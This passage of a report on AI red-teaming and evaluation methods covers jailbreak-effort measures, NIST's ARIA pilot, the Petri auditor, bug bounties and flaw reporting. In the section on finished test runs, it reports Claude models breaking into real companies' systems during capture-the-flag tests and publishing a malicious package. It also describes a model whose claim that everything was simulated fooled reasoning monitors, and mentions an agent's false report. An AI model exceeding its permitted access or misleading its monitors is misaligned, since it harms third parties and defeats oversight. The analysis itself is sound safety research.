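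The strength of the evidence from a campaign that finds no serious failure depends on how likely the testers were to find one if it existed. Suppose a team finds a serious failure in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. If the team also finds a serious failure in 85 per cent of acceptable models, a clean result is only one and a half times as likely from an acceptable model, so it is weak evidence. Kaur's figures are illustrative, but an organiser could measure the detection rate for unsafe models by giving several teams a model with a known weakness and counting how many find it. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The previous section's estimates of undiscovered failure types cannot replace this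 measurement, because they require some findings to start from.

### Testing Kaur's boundary

Kaur's larger aim is to calculate, before a test begins, what a clean result could prove. The method compares the hypothesis that the system fails at some worrying rate p with the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate. Each clean trial is about 1 + p/2 times as likely under the lower rate. An evaluator therefore needs about 4.6/p clean trials to multiply the odds of the lower rate against the higher one by ten. That is 458 trials if p is 1 per cent and about 46,000 if p is one in 10,000.

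Kaur then assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. Under that limit, if the worrying rate is below about one in 70,000, a benchmark result with no failures cannot double the credibility of the lower rate relative to the worrying one. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common failures, but that claims about rare catastrophic failures need other evidence.

This conclusion holds when the assumptions change. If the acceptable rate is a hundredth of the worrying one instead of half, a clean result from 520 trials is still weak evidence. With a worrying rate of one in 1,000, that result is 60 per cent as likely under the worrying rate as under the acceptable one, compared with 77 per cent in Kaur's version. The limit of 100,000 trials is also less arbitrary than it looks. A computer can send more prompts than that, but writing 100,000 prompts that test different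 things would be much harder.

Kaur's most surprising claim, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure, is less secure. Kaur calculates that it is stronger by a factor of 1.4 when a benchmark has 520 prompts and the worrying rate is 1 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but at that rate both results are evidence of safety. An evaluator would expect about five failures at 1 per cent and between two and three at 0.5 per cent, so a single failure also favours the lower rate. The two results support opposite conclusions only when the worrying rate is below about 0.27 per cent, and the clean result is the stronger of the two only when that rate is above 0.13 per cent. Kaur explains in the body of the paper, but not in the abstract, that the worrying rate determines which conclusion a failure supports.

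How strongly a single failure counts as evidence also depends heavily on which failure rates are compared. If the worrying rate is one in 1,000, exactly one failure in 520 trials is about 1.5 times as likely at that rate as at an acceptable rate of one in 2,000. It is about 60 times as likely if the acceptable rate is one in 100,000. An evaluator using Kaur's method should therefore state the acceptable rate in advance and give a reason for it.

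### Measuring effort

Another approach is to measure how hard it was to make the system fail, in expert hours or in money spent before the first serious finding. This is useful when every system fails eventually. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reports finding a universal jailbreak (an attack that works across a range of harmful requests) in every system it tested. The time an expert needed to find one for biological misuse rose by a factor of about 40 between two models released six months apart, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

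Luck could explain part of that rise if each figure comes from a single search. If two models were equally robust and a tester were as likely to succeed in any one minute as in any other, one search would take at least 40 times as long as the other in about 5 per cent of comparisons. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but repeated searches by different experts would measure the rise more reliably.

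Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measure effort in dollars. They work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, which tested models from four companies in June and July 2026. A program combined known attack components at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in any one domain.

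| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per random find | Estimated cost of the first find (median of five domains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $164 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $393 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

The average cost is the total spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who tries each attack on a few requests, tests the promising ones on about 100 requests, and stops at the first that works. Both measures rank the models in the same order.

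The $14,200 figure comes from the rule of three. Where no attack succeeded, Timm and colleagues calculated the cost as if about three had. The same figure appears for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the random search also found nothing, so it mainly reflects the size of the search rather than how strong each model is. It also applies only to attacks drawn from the same collection, which excludes methods that adapt to the model's replies. FAR.AI warns in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that finding no jailbreak is "not a certificate of safety".

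FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model. Yet according to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute had developed one in six hours that worked on every harmful cyber request in its test. OpenAI updated the safeguards afterwards, so the two groups may have tested different systems. But an expert may also have found in six hours a jailbreak that 1,500 prepared attacks missed.

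Judge error affects costs as well as rates. People who checked 600 responses found that FAR.AI's automated judge had missed 23.6 per cent of the successful attacks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76 per cent, barely enough to count as universal. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, the same attack would score about 67 per cent, which is too low. This may be one reason the random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the expert's attacks reached the threshold in biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3.

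### What effort figures assume about the testers

Every effort figure describes a particular kind of attacker. FAR.AI's costs are for someone who already has its software and collection of attacks, and they include the price of using the models but not the attacker's time. Skill also makes a large difference. About 6 per cent of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77 per cent of those designed by the expert, though another expert might have done better or worse than this one. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer than the seven hours its own expert needed.

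Effort also depends on the goal. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the institute (Davies, 2025), reported five hours of effort for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A single number for the whole model would hide that difference. A team that gives up after 40 hours has shown only that it would have needed more than 40 hours for the goals it tried.

Finally, these figures measure the effort of whoever finds an attack first. The 10-minute search used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour one required a new attack. If someone published the new attack and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the next person might also need only 10 minutes.

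## Do people, benchmarks and automated testers find the same failures?

Red-teaming and benchmarks can reveal different failures in the same system, even when both are accurate. The most direct comparison so far is ARIA 0.1, a NIST pilot that ran three kinds of test on the same applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications.

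### Three tests of the same applications

Each application did one or more of three jobs, each with a limit that NIST calls a guardrail. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's diet, and in Pathfinder, it had to give true travel information. These mild tasks stand in for more serious ones, with a spoiler, for example, representing private or dangerous information. An application breaks a guardrail if it gives out something it should withhold or withholds something it should give.

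In NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing checks that an application can do what its maker claims, red-teaming puts it under stress, and field testing shows how people use it in ordinary life. According to the prompts and instructions that NIST (2025) published with the results, model testing used a fixed list of three questions about the series *Friends*, eight about a Fourth of July barbecue and five about a trip to Baltimore. Red-teamers were told to break the guardrails by any means they chose. Field testers looked up a series or planned a meal or trip of their own, and stopped when they had what they needed.

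Seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues, answering questions such as whether the application had broken a guardrail. Red-teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst, and published three examples. It warns against comparing one application with another, so the table is best read along each row.

| Application | Scores | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
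|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | As published | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| | Five shared questions | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| TV Spoilers | As published | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| | Five shared questions | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal Planner | As published | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| | Five shared questions | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

The published scores measure slightly different things in each column, because those for red-teaming and field testing include the testers' own ratings and extra questions for annotators. One extra question scored 7.4 in field testing and 4.7 in red-teaming for all three applications, so it raises the field score regardless of how the application behaves. The second line for each application averages only the five questions that annotators answered for all three kinds of test.

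Red-teaming produced a higher risk score than field testing on every one of those shared questions, and also on the single question about broken guardrails. We would expect this if people who try to cause failures cause more of them than people doing an ordinary task such as planning dinner.

Scores from the fixed prompts are less predictable. They were the lowest for two applications and by far the highest for Meal Planner, probably because of what the prompts ask. The barbecue questions include a nut allergy, a guest with coeliac disease and a request for meat "the more raw, the better", so most of the short list tests the hazard directly. A field tester with no allergies would never raise one. The Baltimore questions ask about trains, taxis and wheelchair access, and none contains a false assumption, so anyone who ran only the fixed prompts would have thought Pathfinder nearly free of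 risk. Red-teamers had instructions to draw out false travel information, with a drive from San Diego to Honolulu as an example.

TV Spoilers is an example of what ordinary users can add. Its published field score is the highest of its three scores because of the testers' own ratings. Its risk score for revealing spoilers was zero, but testers rated the application at the midpoint of the scale for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. They found that it wasn't much use, which someone trying to extract a plot twist might not have recorded. The evidence is thin, though, because all these ratings fall exactly on a step of the answer scale. A single respondent or a median would produce that pattern, but an average over many people probably would not.

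ARIA also compares scores, and two tests can reach the same score through different failures. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST says that human testers can reveal effects nobody knew of beforehand. The pilot could have checked this, because its questionnaire asked red-teamers whether they had drawn out harmful responses outside the scenario, but the example scores leave out the answers. Even inside the scenarios, the uncalibrated labels show that annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of the 741 cases where they reached the guardrail question, and most harms are harder to judge than a spoiler. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning such evaluations, so other organisations can now repeat the comparison. They would learn more by comparing individual failures as well as scores.

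*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) both found that people who adapted to a model's replies often got past defences that had resisted fixed attacks. These results on deliberate attacks are consistent with ARIA's red-team scores.

### Petri and the simulated office

If human testers' advantage is that they adapt, a program that adapts might find the same failures at lower cost. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one language model to test another adaptively.

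A researcher begins with a seed, a short description of a situation and what to look for. For Maria's office, the seed might be to test whether an email assistant passes on its owner's medical details to colleagues. A model called the auditor turns the seed into a scenario and plays every part except the system under test. It writes the assistant's instructions, sends messages in the names of Maria's colleagues, and makes up what the mailbox and calendar return when the assistant uses them. If one line of questioning reveals no problem, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another from there. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on a list of concerns, such as deception. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

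Like a benchmark, Petri has reusable starting points, called seeds, and a common judge. An evaluator can run the same seeds on every model and rerun them when a new version comes out. The rest of the conversation is closer to red-teaming, because the auditor chooses each message based on the model's last reply. Two models given the same seed therefore don't get the same test. If one scores worse, it may be less safe, or the auditor may have found a more effective line of questioning.

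Automation makes it easier to get the independent trials that Kaur's rule requires. An evaluator can restart the auditor a hundred times from the same seed, with nothing carried over between runs, and estimate how often this auditor, starting from this seed, gets the model to fail. But the auditor tends to try the same approaches and miss the same failures in every run, so a hundred runs that find no failures are weaker evidence of safety than a hundred different people each finding none. The seed also isn't a sample of ordinary use, so the estimate doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

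In Maria's case, Petri might well have caught the leak that the benchmark missed. Its judge reviews the calendar calls as well as the replies, so it could flag a diagnosis in an invitation that a search of the replies would miss. The auditor's messages would still have to include a request to move a meeting, which a seed about medical details makes more likely but doesn't guarantee.

However, Petri's auditor makes up the simulated mailbox's contents as it goes along, so there is no second copy to check a report against unless the auditor invents one. In *Agents of Chaos*, such a copy showed that Ash's report was false.

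Judging is automated too, and the first large trial of Petri showed why people should still read the transcripts. Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models and checked, among other things, whether models reported wrongdoing by the organisations they worked for. Some reported supposed wrongdoing that was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Counting the reports would not have distinguished these cases from reports of fraud. Reading the transcripts showed that the models were reacting to the tone of the story more than to any harm in it.

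### When a fix for one test passes another

Some evidence suggests that benchmarks and adaptive audits agree about known failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of failure out of a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes and measured the result on public benchmarks.

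This can easily produce a model that passes the tests without behaving better elsewhere. The researchers therefore tried the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not used, and then under Petri, an auditor that writes new scenarios. The improvements carried over to both, which suggests that the benchmarks had measured more than a response to their own wording.

The agreement is limited to the failures Chen and colleagues chose, which public benchmarks already measured and the paper's title calls "well-characterized". If a fix for deception holds up under an audit for deception, that is reassuring about deception, but it gives no information about failures for which nobody has written a benchmark or a seed.

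### People against a machine, with the goal fixed

Anthropic has compared people with an automated tester on a much narrower task: getting past its classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations with its models for forbidden subjects. The people were taking part in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways past the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 its automated system had met the goal of matching or beating the bounty participants against its biological weapons classifiers. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), counted 54 approaches, of which 30 were found by both, 18 only by people and six only by the machine.

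The automated tester won even though it used only 36 of the approaches, while people used 48. This was possible because Anthropic's goal concerned how substantial the findings were in aggregate, and a few severe findings can outweigh many minor ones. Severity probably matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a classifier will withstand attacks. A developer who wants to repair every weakness still has reason to pay people, because they used 18 approaches that the machine did not.

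The overlap also allows a rough estimate of what both sides missed, using a method that ecologists apply to animals caught in two separate rounds of trapping. The machine found 30 of the people's 48 approaches, or 62.5 per cent. If it was equally likely to find any other approach, then its own 36 are about 62.5 per cent of all there are:

36/0.625 ≈ 58.

Subtracting the 54 already seen leaves about four unseen. This estimate assumes that the two searches were independent, which is doubtful. Widely known approaches are easier for everyone to find, which inflates the overlap between the searches and makes the estimate too low.

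The counts are uncertain. Claude, the model on which Anthropic built the system, also sorted the approaches into groups, using samples of each side's attempts. An approach that both sides used would count as found only by people if it was missing from the machine's sample. The overlap also depends on how broad the groups are, since broader groups would make the two sides look more alike.

Anthropic set the same goal for everyone in this contest, so the result has little bearing on what happens when a tester notices something and changes the goal, as Maria's colleague did when she gave up asking for private mail. The result also comes from exchanges between an attacker and a guarded model. In *Agents of Chaos*, the impersonation of an owner and the accusation by another agent required an owner, other people and several days of shared history, none of which a classifier test includes.

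The contest also left little room for disagreement about what counts as harm, since most people would agree that detailed help with a biological weapon is dangerous. The insulting explanation of a Thai idiom in Singapore's challenge was harder to recognise as harmful. A fair comparison on such failures would need local people to read a sample of the responses the machine passed as well as those it flagged.

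### Failures in finished test runs

Some failures can be found in the records of old tests, without running a new one. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found that a Claude model had entered the systems of a real organisation in six of those runs, which made up three incidents.

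All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to retrieve hidden information, the flag. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

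The model's goal in these exercises is to retrieve a flag. A score that records only whether the model succeeded doesn't show whose computers it entered on the way. The scoring rule in Maria's benchmark had the same weakness, because it covered only the replies and not the calendar. In both cases the evidence existed, but nobody had checked it for these failures. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

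The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't show how often Claude attacks third parties in general, because the tests instructed the model to break into something and ran without the usual safeguards. The incidents also depended on an open connection that the evaluators mistakenly believed they had closed.

Searches of old records can also miss failures. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had been in the records since January 2026.

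Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The scan found all four incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would catch four out of four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the scan, which makes them an easier test than unknown cases. For a stricter test, an outside group could hide some altered transcripts among the 481 million and count how many the scan flags.

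### What a closer reading changed

Close reading also changed Anthropic's view of what had gone wrong. In July it regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later identified two faults in the models, recklessness (a readiness to keep pursuing a task when doing so could cause harm) and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing). It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

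The change came from experiments in which researchers edited the evidence in Mythos 5's transcripts and restarted the model from points partway through its run. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed single results from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier conversation, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

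In the original run, the internal research model, the best-behaved of the three, stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. Anthropic initially cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. But the model kept attacking in most of the repeat runs, so the original transcript was evidence that it could stop but was not typical of its behaviour.

Anthropic found no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release tests. It had never set a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area, but it has now built one. This replica tests for a failure that an earlier benchmark had not scored. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It is hard to estimate rates in real use from these results,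 because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true of the replica.

Automated monitors can do some of this reading from now on, but a model's reasoning can mislead some of them. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Monitors that block actions during a run caught these behaviours reliably. Anthropic has also given METR access, for an initial eight weeks, to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information.

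## How are findings recorded and reproduced?

Because Anthropic had kept full transcripts, it could find its incidents months after they happened and restart a model from the middle of a run. An open-ended test leaves evidence this complete only if someone decides beforehand what to save. Otherwise, six people working with a live mailbox for a week will mostly produce screenshots and recollections, some of which will be wrong.

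### What to save

A good record lets people who weren't there decide whether the failure happened and try to make it happen again.

To decide whether a reported behavior happened, readers need the full transcript with its tool calls, any evidence from outside the conversation, and the judge's verdict with the reasons for it. They also need to know what the tester was trying to do. For example, Shapira wanted to learn whether the agent Ash would reveal a secret to its owner. A reader who didn't know this might think she had wanted Ash to wreck its own mail setup from the start.

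Anyone trying to repeat a failure needs the model's version and settings, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), the tools, and a copy of the memory and files from just before the failure. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. Developers told them that they also need the version, the user's location, and whether the person reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

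Records should also include the time zone and each account's permanent number. In Agents of Chaos, Shapira and colleagues date the chat log of an attack by someone posing as Ash's owner to 10 February, but their record of memory edits puts the attack session on 11 February. A difference in time zones could explain this. The attacker had also taken the owner's display name, so a log with only display names would show the owner giving the orders. The account's permanent number identifies the impostor.

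The following invented record describes the leak from Maria's office.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The assistant named its owner's illness in a meeting invitation to eleven colleagues |
| Time | Thursday 12 March 2026, 10.42, UTC+1 |
| Tester's aim | To move a meeting. She had stopped asking for private mail on Monday |
| System | Assistant release 2.3, reached through the office's web app; model version copied from the provider's status page |
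| Settings | Default randomness, extended reasoning off |
| System prompt | Full copy attached. It asks the assistant to help colleagues with scheduling and has no rule about health |
| Tools | Reads and sends mail, reads and changes the calendar, needs no approval before sending |
| Memory and files | Snapshot of the mailbox, calendar and memory file from 10.40, including notes from the three earlier days |
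| Transcript | All the tester's messages since Monday, with replies and tool calls. The fourth call on Thursday contains the invitation |
| Outside evidence | The invitation as one colleague received it |
| Judges' decision | Failure, high severity. Two people who took no part in the test agreed. Maria says she had told only her manager, and the invitation didn't need to give a reason |
| Reruns | 20 on Friday 13 March, from the snapshot, with the same message and version. The leak recurred in three |

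The judges needed Maria's statement because the transcript doesn't show whether her colleagues already knew. The record also repeats the leak, so the office should restrict access to the original and share a copy with a different medical condition in it. Reruns from the altered copy would be a slightly different test, since the assistant might treat a broken wrist less discreetly than cancer.

Some evidence is illegal to keep. A researcher may commit a crime by possessing sexual images of children, even to document a failure. Only one of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared included any guidance on this.

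### What the published logs leave out

Shapira and colleagues published the Discord logs of *Agents of Chaos*, and each of the sixteen cases on the website links to one. Eight cases also link to one or two session logs from the agent Ash. For the other eight, readers must rely mostly on the chat. In one of these, ten emails with large attachments stopped a mail server. The linked log is a chat channel in which the agent Doug identifies the problem, and the evidence that the server stopped is its owner's statement.

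Much of the study took place outside Discord. Testers sent emails, and one repeatedly rewrote an online document that Ash consulted for its rules. To interpret each of Ash's refusals, a reader needs the document's wording at that time. Ash posted and removed several versions of its account of the deleted secret, and the post in which another agent accused Ash of theft no longer exists.

The file record also has a gap. During the impersonation, Ash's main memory file gained a new name for the agent, "Amber". Ash got its old name back in a separate session, but Agents of Chaos found no recorded rewrite of the main memory file in that session. That file's history therefore can't show how well an agent recovers from such an attack.

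People who were present can also misread an episode when they lack part of the record. Early in the study, some agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, offline. A user had actually been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going.

The logs were good enough to correct the paper. Agents of Chaos' *Suggestions* page lists proposed corrections, each with evidence from a log, and co-authors and reviewers can vote on them. Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos — Website*, the technical notes for the site, describes how a claim in the paper can link to a specific turn in a log, so a checker doesn't have to search days of chat. According to the same notes, the web version rebuilds itself whenever the researchers edit the paper, so anyone who quotes it should give the date.

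### Ruling on reports: the OLMo bounty

At the hacker convention DEF CON 32 in August 2024, organisers tried out a full reporting process on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. In two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*).

A flaw meant unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. The organisers therefore needed a statement of that purpose, and they deliberately included claims that no model could meet. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, which worked together on OLMo's safety, judged whether each report was important, had enough evidence and contradicted the documentation.

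The software saved every prompt and every reply. If a participant sent a prompt 100 times, got three bad answers and submitted only those three, the panel could look up the other 97. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

The panel returned most reports at the first stage of review, most often because the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure and the panel wanted evidence of a systematic one. This is a higher standard than an existence claim has to meet. The panel reasoned that a probabilistic model will sometimes fail, so one bad answer doesn't contradict documentation about its general behaviour. That is sensible for rude remarks or wrong facts, but it would be a poor rule for Maria's assistant, since a single leaked diagnosis is a harm her office would want to hear about.

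Participants found the standard frustrating, and the panel changed its rules during the event, adding $50 awards for interesting single prompts and keeping the $500 awards for systematic failures. Participants could then earn $50 each for mass-produced jailbreaks, so at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying the $50 award for jailbreaks. One security engineer complained about both the original standard and the later restriction, but learned to build a systematic case. He won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. In total he earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid out.

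Because the documentation implied that OLMo could give legal advice, a policy researcher showed that it did so readily and sometimes invented its answers. The panel changed the documentation to exclude legal advice, which another Allen Institute document that participants hadn't seen already excluded. A report of this kind should therefore name the document that the behaviour contradicts, and its version.

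OLMo ran with WildGuard, a second model that screens for harmful requests and replies. While processing reports, the panel found the set-up more permissive than expected. When WildGuard flagged something, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of refusing automatically. Participants didn't know this, and many of their reports reflected that arrangement as much as either model. If a record had given only the version of OLMo, someone checking it later would have looked for the problem in the wrong component.

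The software also gave participants no way to label replies as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgements in free text. McGregor and colleagues consider labelling the most valuable feature they could add. The panel sometimes needed expert knowledge to make its rulings, for example to decide whether a chemical formula was for a dangerous substance. It had suitable experts at hand, but a company receiving reports from ordinary users around the world would need a much wider range.

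### Sending one report to everyone affected

The OLMo panel dealt with one model, whose developer was present. A person who finds a flaw in a commercial product may not know whom to tell, and the same flaw may affect several companies' models. Each company has its own reporting form, and the reporting systems compared in *FLARE-AI* have between seven and 53 fields.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, then built a single form to replace this repeated work. The form produces a flaw report, a structured record that a developer and others can check and act on. Following a 2025 proposal, it accepts any kind of flaw, including those unrelated to security. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the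 last question is yes, the form stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow.

At the end, the reporter can download the report without sending it to anyone. The reporter can also have the system send it to recipients they choose from dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases. By default, the system keeps no copy, which gives the reporter control and avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

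The flaw report form by Longpre and colleagues has only six required fields: the system, the type of flaw, a description, its impact, the time and an identifier for the reporter. Steps for reproducing the flaw, evidence files and the session identifier that lets a developer find its own log are all optional. Longpre and colleagues designed it this way because reporters wanted a short form while recipients wanted detail. This probably brings in more reports, but a report can fill every required field and still be impossible to check.

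Their own example, which describes an attack that extracted part of the weights of commercial models, shows how easily this happens. The system field lists GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description reports weights from two other models, ada and babbage. A developer would have to ask which models the reporter had tested.

Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, and had trouble with ambiguous terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues corrected these problems, but left it to later work to study whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

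### Reproducibility as an entry requirement

OpenAI required entrants to submit reproducible reports in a three-week red-teaming contest in August 2025. The target was gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI had just released for anyone to download. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) writes that the prize pool was $500,000 and that the contest was for "novel" vulnerabilities.

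Infosecurity Magazine reported that each entry could contain up to five distinct issues, with a detailed and reproducible report. According to the event listing, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, entrants had to submit a write-up covering their strategy, how they found the issues, the tools they used, the threat and the lessons learned, plus a separate data file for each finding. They could also include a notebook of code to reproduce the results.

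Downloadable models are well suited to reproducing findings because anyone can test the same copy years later, and the developer can't change or withdraw it. Whoever repeats the test still needs the original tester's settings and system prompt, and the software that runs the model can also affect its replies.

The large response made checking harder. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a Munich research centre, reports more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries. Each entry could include up to five issues, so the judges could have received 3,000 findings, 15 times the number of reports that occupied the OLMo panel for two days. The judges chose ten top submissions, including one by Holistic AI, and gave some others honourable mentions. Durner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* quotes the jury as calling one of these "particularly interesting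 work".

Readers can't tell from such praise whether a judge reran the experiment. A finding that won no prize may still have been true but already known. The emphasis on novelty also gave teams little reason to repeat one another's experiments, although this would have been unusually easy because everyone had the same model on their computer.

### Why the same request gets a different result

A valid finding can fail to recur for several reasons. The simplest is that models choose their words partly at random. Setting the sampling temperature to zero reduces this variation, but then the rerun no longer matches the conditions in which the failure occurred.

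The model may also have changed. Longpre and colleagues note that users of a hosted service often can't see which version they are using, and that a flaw may stop appearing once the developer has repaired it. If a rerun a month later finds nothing, the original report may have been wrong or the repair may have worked. A developer can eventually retire the model, and then no one outside the company can rerun anything. The best protection is to rerun a finding on the day someone reports it.

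With agents, the test conditions change too. Ash's memory was different after the impersonation from what its attacker had first encountered, and an upgrade partway through the study repaired the agents' scheduled tasks. Other companies' websites can also affect results. Doug had downloaded a research paper, but when the agent Mira tried to fetch the same paper later that day, the website required proof that she was human.

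Finally, testers improvise. Another tester would have rewritten the rules differently after Ash refused to follow the online document. A script of the successful messages would leave out the skill of responding to a refusal, which may be the most important part of the attack.

### What a number of reruns can show

In the sample record, the office restored the snapshot, sent the same request 20 times and saw the leak three times. The estimated rate is 3/20, or 15 per cent. The estimate excludes the original leak, since that failure was the reason the office reran the exchange.

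Three leaks in 20 reruns give only a rough estimate of the true leak rate. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 38 per cent, so the leak might recur once in 30 requests or more than once in three. If the true rate were 3.2 per cent, 20 reruns would produce three or more leaks only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 37.9 per cent, they would produce three or fewer equally rarely.

Small numbers of reruns are even less informative when nothing happens. A failure with a rate of 5 per cent is absent from five independent reruns with a probability of

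0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77 per cent.

| True rate of the failure | Absent from 5 reruns | Absent from 20 reruns | Absent from 60 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 5% |
| 15% | 44% | 4% | under 0.1% |

A developer who tries to reproduce each reported failure five times, and closes the report if it never appears, will dismiss most real failures that occur in 5 per cent of runs. It takes 59 reruns to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing such a failure at least once.

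Checking a repair also takes many reruns. Suppose the office installs a new version and sees no leaks in 20 reruns, compared with three in the 20 runs before it. If the new version were no better, three leaks in 40 runs would all fall in the first 20 about 12 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging, but the office should run more tests before it tells Maria that the problem is gone.

These figures apply only to one request sent from one saved state. They show how often this exchange goes wrong, which helps the developer find the cause.

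### Replaying, recreating and generalising

The office might want to know whether the same exchange fails again, whether the same situation leads to a failure, or whether the assistant has a broader weakness. Each question needs a different kind of rerun.

To replay the exchange, the office restores the snapshot and sends the original message. In a long conversation, it also has to keep the assistant's earlier replies, because the tester's next message may not make sense after new ones. A replay can confirm that the record is accurate and give a developer a case to work on. It can also show that a transcript was unusual. In one run, Anthropic's research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic repeated the run, the model usually kept going.

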